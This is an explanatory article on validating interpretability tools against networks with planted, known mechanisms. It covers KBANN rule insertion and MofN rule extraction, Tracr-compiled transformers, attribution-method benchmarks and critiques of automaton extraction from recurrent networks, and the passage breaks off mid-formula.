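# Testing interpretability tools on networks with planted mechanisms, from KBANN rule insertion to compiled transformers

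## Why interpretability tools are tested on networks with a known answer

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple numerical functions. Training adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Interpretability tools try to recover all or part of that procedure. Some mark the parts of an input that a decision depended on, some convert the network into if-then rules, and some identify the internal components behind a particular behaviour. An ordinary trained network has no independent record of its procedure to check the results against.

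One remedy is to put a known mechanism, called a planted ground truth, into a network and see whether the tool finds it. Two methods of inserting mechanisms make this test possible. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, which turns if-then rules into the starting weights of a small network and then trains it on examples. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

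### Convincing accounts that are wrong

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis flagged parts of the fish's brain as predictive of the emotional situations because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from machine learning, in which several families of tools return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained, so they contain no learned mechanism for the task. In one demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews went through a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. Some of its internal activity correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on that activity could partly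 predict the answer. A statistical correction would remove these correlations, but not the harder cases, where an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

A tool can also score well while missing most of the true features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something meaningful. It is usually judged by explained variance, the share of the variation in the original activity that the sum reproduces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. When some features were common and others rare, as in practice, all four designs reached an explained variance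 of about 71 percent, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The activity came from a formula, not a network, so the experiment assumes that real networks also store information as sparse sums of features.

Indirect checks on ordinary networks can also mislead. In one common check, researchers delete the inputs that a tool ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose a network answers "yes" when either of two inputs is on, and both are on. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so the check marks that input as irrelevant, although the network responds to it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe the general difficulty in *INTERPBENCH*. Validating a procedure for checking explanations requires testing whether it separates true explanations from false ones, but nobody knows the true ones for the networks of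 interest. Researchers can use explanations worked out by hand, but these take a lot of work to produce and may be wrong.

### The test in four steps

The planted test avoids this difficulty. Researchers plant a mechanism in a network, verify that the network works by that mechanism, run the tool without giving it the answer, and score its explanation against the planted mechanism.

A network with a known answer serves as a positive control. A laboratory that screens blood for a virus also tests a sample to which the staff have added the virus. If the test misses it there, a clean result from a patient means little. The random network in the salmon studies is a negative control, in which the tool should find nothing. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability without known cases to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. They treat success on a compiled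 model as a minimum requirement, because such models are simpler and tidier than learned ones.

### Units, transformers and circuits

The networks of the KBANN period consist of units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the link and adds up the products. It then compares the sum with its own bias, which works as a threshold, and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

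activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − bias))

With two inputs of weight 4 and a bias of 6, the unit's activation is about 0.88 when both inputs are on and about 0.12 when only one is. (Later networks usually add the bias instead of subtracting it, which changes only its sign.)

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its results to. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every other position, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer passes the numbers at each position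 separately through a small network of units.

One of Lindner and colleagues' compiled models computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An MLP layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to and including each position. On the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The model's other two layers do nothing. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. The circuit for this task consists of the MLP layer, the attention head and the connection between them.

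Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something else and seeing whether the output changes. The replacement can take three forms, and the letter-counting model shows how they differ. In the example "xacx", the correct output at the last position is 1/2, and the component to ablate is the MLP layer that makes the marks.

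- Zero ablation sets all the marks to 0, and the output falls to 0.
- Mean ablation sets each mark to its average over many inputs. If each token is "x" a quarter of the time, every mark becomes 1/4, and so does the output.
- Resample ablation copies in the marks that the layer produces on another input. With "axxx" as the other input the marks are 0, 1, 1, 1, and the output is 3/4.

Resampling from a chosen second input is also called an interchange intervention. Gupta and colleagues define its result as the model's output on a base input when one component has the activation it would take on a source input. Different kinds of ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same component. In the example, mean ablation sets the mark to 1/4, a value the layer never produces, and so puts the model in a state it would not otherwise enter. An interchange intervention uses only values that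 the component does take. It also allows a sharper check, because a researcher who knows the program can make the same swap in it and predict the exact output, which here is 3/4.

### What was planted, what the network uses, and how it behaves

Verification is a separate step because the mechanism researchers planted, the mechanism the network now uses, and the network's input-output behaviour may not match.

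After training, a network may use a different mechanism from the one planted in it. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, inserted biologists' rules for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. One group of rules concerned the "conformation", or twist, of the DNA, but the trained network no longer used them. A tool that left out the conformation rules would therefore have described the trained network correctly, even though its account would not have matched the rules that were inserted.

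Accuracy alone can't show whether a network uses only its planted mechanism, because behaviour can stay the same while the mechanism changes. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting model into a smaller residual stream. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its internal activity no longer matched the original's. It appeared to store each token's target position as a single number, where the compiled model had used a separate slot for every possible position. Gupta and colleagues describe how a network can give perfect answers, and its planted components can respond correctly to every interchange intervention, while components outside the plant also influence the output.

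An interpretability tool is supposed to describe the mechanism a network uses. Scoring the tool against the planted mechanism is fair only where the network uses that mechanism. Otherwise, the test can penalize correct descriptions and reward wrong ones.

### Earlier planted tests on images

The same problem had already come up in tests of feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to the prediction. For images, the scores form a heat map. In these tests, researchers plant a correlation in the training data and rely on training to build the mechanism.

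Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these pictures classified 97 percent of backgrounds correctly when no animal was present, which they took as proof that it had learned the planted association. They then compared the tools' heat maps with an ideal map that puts all importance on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that a network trained on the same pictures could also do well on the animals alone. Nothing forced the network to rely only on the background, so a map confined to the background was not the right answer.

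Zhou and colleagues closed that gap in their own test. They took photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, with even odds, so that nothing about the birds could predict them. They then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50 percent. (If each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, the expected accuracy is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.) Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95 percent accuracy, so these must have relied on the alteration. A correct heat map for such a network should place nearly all the importance inside the region where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered images, since a missing watermark is evidence too. The best of five methods was SHAP, which divides credit among pixels by a rule from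 game theory. When the region covered 40 percent of the image, SHAP put 69 percent of the importance there on average, compared with the 40 percent expected from randomly scattered scores. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before anyone applies a tool to the network they care about.

An interpretability tool can highlight a planted feature even when the network does not use it. *Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained on images where a watermark predicted the label, images where it carried no information, and images without watermarks. On watermarked images, all five attribution methods tested highlighted the watermark for every network, and their maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network. A high score on a planted feature is therefore weak evidence that a tool shows what the network uses, unless the tool gives a different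 result for a network that does not use the feature.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built such a comparison into their design. They pasted objects into scenes, trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked whether a tool gave the object more importance in the object network. To verify that only the object network relied on the objects, they removed them. The object network's accuracy fell to 9.7 percent, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy did not fall. Zhou and colleagues were not fully satisfied with this check either, since a network may fail on such edited pictures just because they differ from its training data.

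### KBANN and Tracr had different aims

Lindner and colleagues name these image tests as the work closest to their own. Their paper does not cite KBANN, and there is no documented evidence that their method derives from it, so the two are only compared here. Lindner and colleagues saw their method as new because a compiled transformer carries out a readable program from beginning to end, whereas a planted correlation fixes the right answer for only part of what an image classifier does.

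Towell and Shavlik inserted rules mainly to get more accurate classifiers. Their 1994 paper lists extracting rules from the trained network as an optional last step, outside the paper's scope. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, argues that networks that start from rules train faster and do better on new examples, which matters most where examples are scarce. Towell and Shavlik were also concerned with understanding the network. In their 1993 paper, which is about extraction, they call a trained network a "black box" whose reliability is hard to trust. They also used artificial problems with known correct rules in that paper, because with the DNA data they could not say in which ways the biologists' rules were wrong. These artificial problems are the closest their work comes to a planted test in the sense used here.

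Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, wanted models on which to test tools, so they judged failure differently. The promoter rules inserted into KBANN recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data, so the network had to depart from them to be useful, and each departure that improved its accuracy was a success. When the compressed sorting model departed from its program, Lindner and colleagues called it a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer gave the exact ground truth.

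## How KBANN writes rules into a network

KBANN starts from a set of if-then rules that an expert believes to be roughly correct. Each rule has one conclusion and one or more conditions, and each condition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "there is a T at this position". Such rules are called propositional. They contain no variables, because the learning methods of the time could not handle variables. Towell and Shavlik also required that no conclusion depend on itself, even through other rules, but only to keep training simple.

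A rule's conditions can describe the input directly or be the conclusions of other rules, so a rule set usually forms a hierarchy. KBANN turns the intermediate conclusions into hidden units, which sit between the input and output units. If a rule set has no intermediate conclusions, the network has no hidden units, and each output can depend only on a weighted sum of the inputs.

### From rules to units and links

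Towell and Shavlik illustrate the translation with five rules:

- A if B and Z
- B if C and D
- B if E and F and G
- Z if Y and not X
- Y if S and T

B has two alternative rules, and KBANN gives each its own unit. B′ stands for "C and D", B″ stands for "E and F and G", and B is true if either B′ or B″ is true.

The extra units are necessary. Suppose C, D, E, F and G all linked directly to B, which becomes active when the weighted sum exceeds its bias. The weights from C and D would have to add up to more than the bias, and so would the weights from E, F and G, so all five would add up to more than twice the bias. If the five conditions are then split into two groups, C, E and F in one and D and G in the other, the weights of at least one group must exceed the bias. That group would activate B whatever the weights, although neither group satisfies a rule.

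After the rewriting, the final conclusion A becomes the network's output unit, the intermediate conclusions B, B′, B″, Y and Z become hidden units, and the eight remaining letters become input units. Each condition in a rule becomes a heavily weighted link from the condition's unit to the conclusion's unit, and the weight is negative if the rule negates the condition.

This network can do only what its rules cover, and the rules may omit something important. KBANN therefore adds input units for features that an expert considers relevant but no rule uses, and extra hidden units if the user asks for them. It also assigns each unit a level, which is the length of the unit's longest path down to an input. In the example, B′, B″ and Y are at level 1, B and Z at level 2, and A at level 3. KBANN then adds a link with weight zero between any two units on neighbouring levels that are not yet linked.

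Finally, KBANN adds a random number to every weight and bias. These numbers are too small to affect the outputs, but without them, units with identical links would receive identical corrections during training and stay identical.

A user can mark a rule as "definitional", which means its unit gets no light links and its weights stay fixed during training. Towell and Shavlik used this option for definitions, such as a symbol that means "C or T". It would also suit tests with planted mechanisms, because a frozen unit computes the same function of its inputs after training, although the units above it may stop using its output.

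### Weights and biases

A plain condition gets a link of weight ω and a negated condition a link of weight −ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they found by trial to work well. The bias depends on the type of rule:

- For an "and" rule with P positive conditions, the bias is (P − 1/2) × ω.
- For an "or" between alternatives, the bias is ω/2.

Take the rule "A if B and C and not D". The weights are 4, 4 and −4. There are two positive conditions, so the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The sigmoid then gives these activations:

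| B | C | D | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Activation of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| on | off | off | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| on | on | on | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| off | off | off | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

The bias lies halfway between 8, the sum when the rule holds, and 4, the highest sum when it fails. For an "or", the bias of 2 also lies halfway between two sums: 0 when no alternative is true and 4 when exactly one is. KBANN also accepts rules that require at least n conditions from a list to be true, and sets their bias to (n − 1/2) × ω. For a rule that requires two out of four, the bias is 3ω/2, or 6. An "or" is the case where n is 1, and an "and" without negations is the case where n equals the length of the list.

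Towell and Shavlik credit Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and later Stephen Kleene, with building logic out of threshold units. They claim only the idea of training the resulting networks as their own contribution. Training by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, needs a smooth function such as the sigmoid instead of a sharp threshold.

The smooth function makes the translation less exact. Towell and Shavlik state that the untrained network makes the same classifications as its rules. They give an informal argument for this and cite Towell's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), for the proofs. The size of ω matters because an active unit's activation falls short of 1, and the shortfall can grow from level to level. Consider three levels of "and" rules with two conditions each, where every input condition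 is true. With ω = 4, the activations are 0.88 at the first level, 0.74 at the second and 0.48 at the third, which is below one half even though every rule holds. With ω = 8, they stay above 0.97 at all three levels. Anyone who uses such a network as planted ground truth should therefore compare it with its rules both before and after training.

### The promoter rules

The main real-world example is recognizing promoters in bacterial DNA. Michiel Noordewier, a colleague of Towell and Shavlik, drew up 14 rules from the biological literature. Under the top rule, a sequence is a promoter if it has both "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires "minus-35" and "minus-10", two sites about 35 and 10 positions before the start of the gene, where the protein that copies genes binds to the DNA. Conformation, the twist of the DNA, must align these two sites.

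Minus-35, minus-10 and conformation each have four alternative rules, and each rule is a pattern of letters at stated positions. One minus-35 rule requires the letters TTGACA starting 36 positions before the gene. The patterns for conformation range from 3 to 17 letters.

Each example is a sequence of 57 nucleotides, each A, G, C or T. Fifty come before the start of the gene and seven belong to it. Every position has four input units, one per letter, which makes 228 inputs. The letters in the rules produce 77 heavy links from these inputs, and another 16 heavy links connect the units above the inputs. Towell and Shavlik say the network has about 3,000 links, so the rules supply about 3 percent of them. The rest are light links, which let training use positions and letters that the rules ignore.

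Some of the heavy links are logically redundant. Noordewier's rules came from several publications, and nobody removed the overlaps. One minus-35 rule requires only TTGAC, so it holds whenever the longer TTGACA rule does. Deleting the longer rule would not change which sequences the rule set classifies as promoters. An extraction tool that omitted it would reproduce the logic correctly but miss a unit that is in the network. A fair score would have to specify in advance whether it measures recovery of the logic or of the units.

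The data consist of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, taken at random from a DNA fragment that presumably contains no promoters, since the copying protein does not bind to it. The rules alone reject all 106 examples, so they classify 50 percent correctly.

The rules fail because they require an exact match to typical sequences, and real promoters vary. In the minus-10 patterns, each of the three most characteristic letters has about a 0.85 probability of appearing. If the letters varied independently, all three would appear in only about 61 percent of promoters (0.85³), and the rules also require matches to a minus-35 pattern and a conformation pattern. Towell and Shavlik call the rules useless as a classifier but still regard them as a good source of information about where to look.

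These 106 examples also can't show whether the insertion worked. If someone deleted every heavy link, the output unit would keep its bias of 6 and receive almost no input, so the network would reject all 106 sequences and score the same 50 percent. A proper check would need artificial sequences that satisfy the rules and others that break only one condition.

### Automata in recurrent networks

Other researchers inserted rules that involve memory. A finite-state automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Transition rules determine its next state from the current state and the next symbol. A recurrent network can imitate an automaton because part of its output at one step becomes input at the next. Giles and Omlin (1992), in *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, used networks whose weights apply to pairs of units, one for the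 state and one for the symbol, so that transitions map easily onto weights. Inserting even a small fraction of the transitions shortened training by orders of magnitude. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, inserted rules, some of them wrong, for a randomly generated grammar that they knew in full, then compared them with the rules they extracted after training. This makes their experiment closer to a planted test than the promoter work. Maclin and Shavlik (1993), in *Using Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Improve Algorithms*, extended KBANN to automata under the name FSKBANN. They inserted a standard algorithm that predicts whether each building block of a protein belongs to a helix, a strand or a loose coil. One of its rules makes a position "coil" if the previous position was "helix" and certain helix-breaking blocks are present, so the network receives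 its own last prediction as an input. Shavlik also lists groups that inserted fuzzy-logic rules and mathematical equations.

### What insertion leaves behind for rule extraction

Extracting rules is easier from a KBANN network than from one that started with random weights, partly because the hidden units have names. A rule can refer to the minus-35 unit by name, for example, and a biologist will know what it means. Towell and Shavlik describe earlier work by Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who wrote rules that led straight from inputs to outputs because the hidden units in an ordinary network have no names. Even with a limit of four conditions per rule, Saito and Nakano obtained more than 400 rules for one of the 23 outputs.

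The layout also helps by breaking one large problem into small ones. An extraction method can determine when minus-35 is active, then when minus-10 is, and combine the two at the unit for contact. But the layout alone contains little of the rules' content. Towell and Shavlik tested this by copying promoter networks and resetting all the rule-based weights and biases to random values within 0.5 of zero. After training, the copies did worse on new sequences than the full KBANN networks, and no better than ordinary networks.

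Before training, the weights also fall into three groups, at almost exactly 4, −4 and 0. Training spreads them out, but they tend to stay in loose clusters. The extraction method MofN treats the links in a cluster as interchangeable, so it can replace a long list of separate rules with one of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Towell and Shavlik, who developed MofN, state that it requires a network that began with rules.

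KBANN is a weaker test of extraction tools when the tool receives the names of the intermediate conclusions and weights already sorted into groups. MofN takes the names in its rules from the inserted rules, on the assumption that training has not changed what each unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they cite work by Richard Sutton suggesting that this may not hold in general. Success with this help is weak evidence that a tool would work on a network that formed its own intermediate concepts.

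## Training the network and checking which rules come back out

Training changes the weights that the rules supplied. Towell and Shavlik stopped training a network when its output was within 0.2 of the desired value on every training example, when it had processed each example 500 times, or when five passes through the data brought no improvement. They also shrank every weight by a tiny fraction after each example, which pulls unneeded links toward zero. Extraction then turns the altered weights back into rules. A researcher can compare these rules with the ones that went in, with the correct rules for the problem (if anyone knows them), or with the behaviour of the trained network. An extractor can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

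### Two extractors and their assumptions

Towell and Shavlik compared two extractors, SUBSET and MofN. Both examine the network one unit at a time and look for conditions that push the unit's weighted sum above its bias.

SUBSET lists sets of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on, whatever the other inputs are, and writes each set as a rule. It is Towell and Shavlik's version of methods that Saito and Nakano and, separately, L. M. Fu had published earlier. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra link, so Towell and Shavlik capped the number of rules per unit. Even with this cap, SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters.

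MofN groups links of similar weight and sets each link's weight to its group's average. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has a bias of 10.9, three links with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. One heavy link plus all four light ones gives 10.5, which is below the bias, and two heavy links alone give 12.2, which is above it. The light links never change whether the unit switches on, so MofN deletes them and writes "at least 2 of these 3". Before writing the rules, it retrains the biases with the weights frozen, because averaging and deleting can change when a unit switches on.

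The arithmetic often does not settle whether a group matters. In those cases, MofN runs the training examples through the network with that group's input set to zero, and keeps the group only if this switches the unit on or off in at least one example. Because of this zero ablation, the extracted rules depend on the training examples as well as the weights.

Both extractors assume that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, so that each link carries either its full weight or nothing and each unit can be treated as a yes-or-no rule. They also assume that units keep their meanings during training. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik wrote that their examination of trained networks confirmed both assumptions. By 1993 they said only that meanings were usually stable.

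The on-or-off assumption holds best for units that came from rules. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added hidden units with small random weights to a network built from rules. After training, the activations of the rule-based units were almost always close to 0 or 1, but those of the added units were less reliably so. To make the network suit the rule extractor, the researchers had to make the sigmoid progressively steeper during training for some of the added units, which pushed their activations toward 0 or 1.

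Backpropagation also gives a reason to expect meanings to drift, because it makes the largest changes to the weights that affect the error most. *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* (Sutton, 1986) gives the example of three hidden units that feed an output through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, a change to the incoming weights of the unit with the outgoing weight of 10 has 100 times the effect of the same change at the unit with 0.1. When new examples call for a new feature, training therefore tends to rework a unit that is already useful rather than an idle one.

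In a KBANN network, the planted units are the ones with heavy outgoing links, so Sutton's argument applies to them in particular. The sigmoid is flatter when a unit is nearly on or off, so such a unit receives smaller corrections, but this offsets only part of the effect of the heavy links. At an activation of 0.88, the slope is still about two-fifths of its maximum.

According to Towell and Shavlik, large shifts occur when the inserted rules lack a term that the problem requires, and training alters an existing unit to fill the gap. A unit named "minus-35" might then respond to something else as well, and a rule extracted under that name would describe the unit correctly but mislead the reader. Adding hidden units makes such shifts less likely, but the added units have no names. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the system should at least flag rules whose units have shifted. They judge stability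 by inspection and give no measure of drift.

### The MONK's problems

Towell and Shavlik used the MONK's problems to test whether MofN recovers correct rules. These are artificial tasks on which Sebastian Thrun and colleagues had compared 25 learning algorithms. Each case is a figure described by six features: head shape, body shape, whether it smiles, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. The features allow 432 combinations, so a researcher can test every possible input.

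In problem 1, a figure is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In problem 2, it is a monk if exactly two of these six statements are true: its head is round, its body is round, it smiles, it holds a sword, its jacket is red, it wears a tie. Writing problem 2 with ordinary "and" rules would take 15 rules, one for each pair of statements, with six conditions each. In MofN's notation, it takes one rule, which requires that at least two of the six statements are true and not at least three.

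Towell and Shavlik deliberately inserted faulty versions of these rules. In some versions they removed a condition from every rule, in some they added an unnecessary condition to every rule, and in others they replaced a correct condition with an unnecessary one. For problem 1 they also reversed conditions, so that a rule might require a jacket that was not red. For problem 2 they also changed the required number, for example to "exactly three" or "two or more". This gave five variants of problem 1 and 15 of problem 2.

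For each variant, they built a network from the faulty rules and trained a copy on a small share of the 432 cases. Once the copy classified its training cases correctly, they extracted rules with both methods and tested the network and the two rule sets on all 432 cases. If any of the three made a mistake, they repeated this with a fresh copy of the untrained network and a slightly larger training set. They stopped when all three were perfect or the training set contained every case. They measured difficulty by the size of the smallest training set that each of the three needed, averaged over 25 repetitions.

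MofN returned the original, uncorrupted rules in four of the five variants of problem 1 and added several useless conditions in the fifth. For problem 2, it extracted the correct rules in every variant it learned. SUBSET usually needed more examples than either MofN or the network. On one variant of problem 1, it never produced a perfect rule set, although the network reliably learned the task from half the cases.

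In seven of the 15 variants of problem 2, the network could not learn even its training data, and Towell and Shavlik left these variants out of the averages. Swapping a single required condition for an unnecessary one was enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned problem 2 reliably from 47 percent of the cases, so starting with some faulty rules was worse than starting with no rules. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that training would discard bad rules, but the networks got stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves. The extractors rarely found the correct rules in such networks, but this is little evidence about how well the extractors work, since the networks had not learned those rules.

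The experiment scored extractors on whether they recovered the correct rules, so an extractor that returned the rules Towell and Shavlik had inserted would have failed. The 432 cases are all the possible inputs, so any rule set that classifies every one correctly is logically equivalent to the correct rules. Such a rule set could still lack their compact form, which Towell and Shavlik judged mainly by counting its conditions.

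No independent record showed how the trained networks reached their answers. Many different settings of the weights classify all 432 cases correctly, and in some of them the light links could contribute to the classification. The conclusion that the networks used the extracted rules was inferred from the match between those rules and the known solution.

The extracted rules did not always match the network they came from. In all but one of the variants that the networks could learn, MofN's rules classified all 432 cases correctly with fewer training examples than the network needed. With training sets of intermediate size, the rules therefore made no mistakes while the network still made some. Towell and Shavlik explain that the low-weight links had picked up accidental correlations, and that MofN removed these correlations when it removed the links.

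Suppose such a network correctly classifies 412 of 432 cases and MofN's rules correctly classify all 432. The rules disagree with the network on 20 cases, so their fidelity is 95 percent. An extractor that described the network exactly would reproduce the 20 mistakes, so its rules would not yet count as correct in this experiment.

### Fidelity on the DNA problems

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity directly on two DNA problems: recognising promoters and recognising splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. Each splice-junction example is a sequence of 60 nucleotides, and the network classifies its centre as the beginning of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither. The inserted rules classified 61 percent of these examples correctly, largely because half of them are "neither" and the rules usually gave that answer.

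The table gives the share of training examples on which the extracted rules and the network gave the same answer.

| Problem | Extractor | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The promoter figures for MofN cannot all be exact, because the overall rate (99) should lie between the rates for the two groups that make it up (98 and 10). The large gap between the last two columns appears in every row, so it does not depend on this error.

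Overall agreement was high partly because the networks were seldom wrong on examples they had trained on. If a network classifies 97 percent of examples correctly, perfectly correct rules will agree with it on 97 percent of them, even if the rules come from a textbook instead of the network. The examples the network gets wrong distinguish rules that describe the network from rules that describe the problem. On those examples, MofN's rules agreed with the network only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for splice junctions. The promoter problem has only two classes, so rules that disagree with a wrong answer must be right. MofN's rules therefore corrected about nine in ten of the network's errors on that problem.

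That is useful to someone who wants a better classifier, but not to someone who wants to know why the network made those errors. According to Towell and Shavlik, fidelity matters mainly for understanding the network and for transferring what it has learned to another system.

They attribute the difference to overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training examples as well as real patterns. In their earlier tests, MofN's promoter rules did better on new sequences than the networks they came from. With a training method meant to reduce overfitting, the networks caught up, while the accuracy of the rules hardly changed. This supports their explanation, but it also means that MofN leaves out part of what the network has learned, and a tool meant to describe the network should report that part too.

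### Why the conformation rules disappeared

The rules extracted for promoters were looser than the ones inserted. One inserted rule for minus-35 required all six letters of CTTGAC, while one extracted rule required any three of five of those letters. The "conformation" rules were missing, and the extracted rule for a promoter required only minus-35 and minus-10.

Towell and Shavlik treat this as a finding about biology and conclude that nucleotides outside the two binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. As evidence that MofN was not responsible, they point out that SUBSET's rules also lacked conformation. EITHER, a program that corrects rules directly without a network, also dropped the conformation rules. LINUS, which learns new rules from the inputs together with the conclusions of the old ones, seldom used them. Their 1991 paper makes the narrower claim that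 the deletion reflects a property of the data.

The evidence fits the narrower claim better. These programs all learned from the same small set of sequences, so their agreement makes a fault in MofN unlikely but can't correct for a bias in the examples. The conformation patterns were also so strict that dropping them could help any program accept real promoters, even if a looser form of the hypothesis were true.

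An ablation could test whether the trained network had really stopped using conformation. A researcher would hold the conformation unit at a fixed value and count how many classifications change. MofN's zeroing step is similar, but it operates on a simplified copy of the network in which the weights are already averages. Towell and Shavlik do not report this ablation on the original network.

### An extractor that relies on the planting

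The main limitation Towell and Shavlik give for MofN is that it depends on networks that began as rules. According to their 1991 paper, networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. Planting rules supplies names, clustered weights and, as the added units showed, much of the on-or-off behaviour. A good result therefore reflects KBANN and MofN together.

The added units provide a partial test of MofN without this help, since no rule determined what they should detect. Towell and colleagues used them in the splice-junction network because the inserted rules lacked some necessary intermediate terms. In a typical set of rules extracted from these units, 14 of the 20 conditions reappeared in at least six of nine other training runs, and the rules identified sites that the researchers considered biologically significant. This suggests that MofN can extract rules for some features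 that nobody inserted. But the researchers had designed the units to be easy to interpret. Each one received input from only 20 neighbouring nucleotides and fed only one output, and the rules were named after the stretch of DNA that the unit covered. The added units also had a smaller task, because the inserted rules did much of the classifying.

The choice of problems also helped MofN. The correct rule for MONK's problem 2 has the form that MofN produces. Towell and Shavlik suspect that the same is true of promoters, where a protein may bind once enough of several possible chemical bonds have formed. Both sets of DNA rules were also too strict, and KBANN corrects that kind of error slightly better than other kinds. Towell and Shavlik therefore call for tests on a broader range of problems.

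### Kolen's objection to extracted automata

Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network is also difficult because the network's state is a list of continuous numbers, whereas an automaton's states are discrete. The usual methods divide the space of possible activations into regions, treat each region as a state, and record which region follows which for every input symbol. Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), argued that the resulting automaton may reflect how the researcher divided the space rather than what the network does.

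In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Nearby activations need not meet this condition. Kolen simulated a small network with three state units whose output was A or B, depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the points were still close together and gave the same output. By the seventh step they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Using smaller regions to define the states only postpones the problem. An extracted automaton must eventually allow several next states where the deterministic network has only one.

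Kolen also showed that the kind of machine a researcher finds can depend on the measurement. In one example, an observer watches a dot on a turning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. The record consists of runs of "r" followed by runs of "l" of almost equal length. Taken over wheels of many speeds, these sequences form a language that no finite-state automaton can recognise, because it would have to store how many times "r" had occurred. A context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of description, can generate them. If the observer watches the same wheels but divides the circle into three regions, the sequences require a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

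Kolen acknowledges that the objection has limits. Grouping similar activations works in feed-forward networks, where signals pass through each layer once, because each layer keeps neighbouring points together. Towell and Shavlik's DNA and MONK's networks are feed-forward. Kolen also accepts extraction as a way to design an automaton, since the designer then discards the network. The objection applies to researchers who present the automaton as an account of how the network works.

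Some researchers responded by changing the network. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced its continuous activations with a step function, and Das and Mozer made it group its states during training. Kolen replied that the states in Zeng and colleagues' network form clusters only because the step function forces them to, as in a digital circuit. Like the steeper sigmoid in the KBANN work, these changes make extraction more reliable by restricting the networks to which it applies.

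Another reply is mathematical. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its activations to mirror the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter on recurrent networks, spells out what it takes for a network to behave as an automaton. Each state i of the automaton has its own region Xᵢ of activations, and no two regions overlap. If the automaton moves from state j to state i on symbol k, the network's update for that symbol, fₖ, must carry every point of one region into the other:

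fₖ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ

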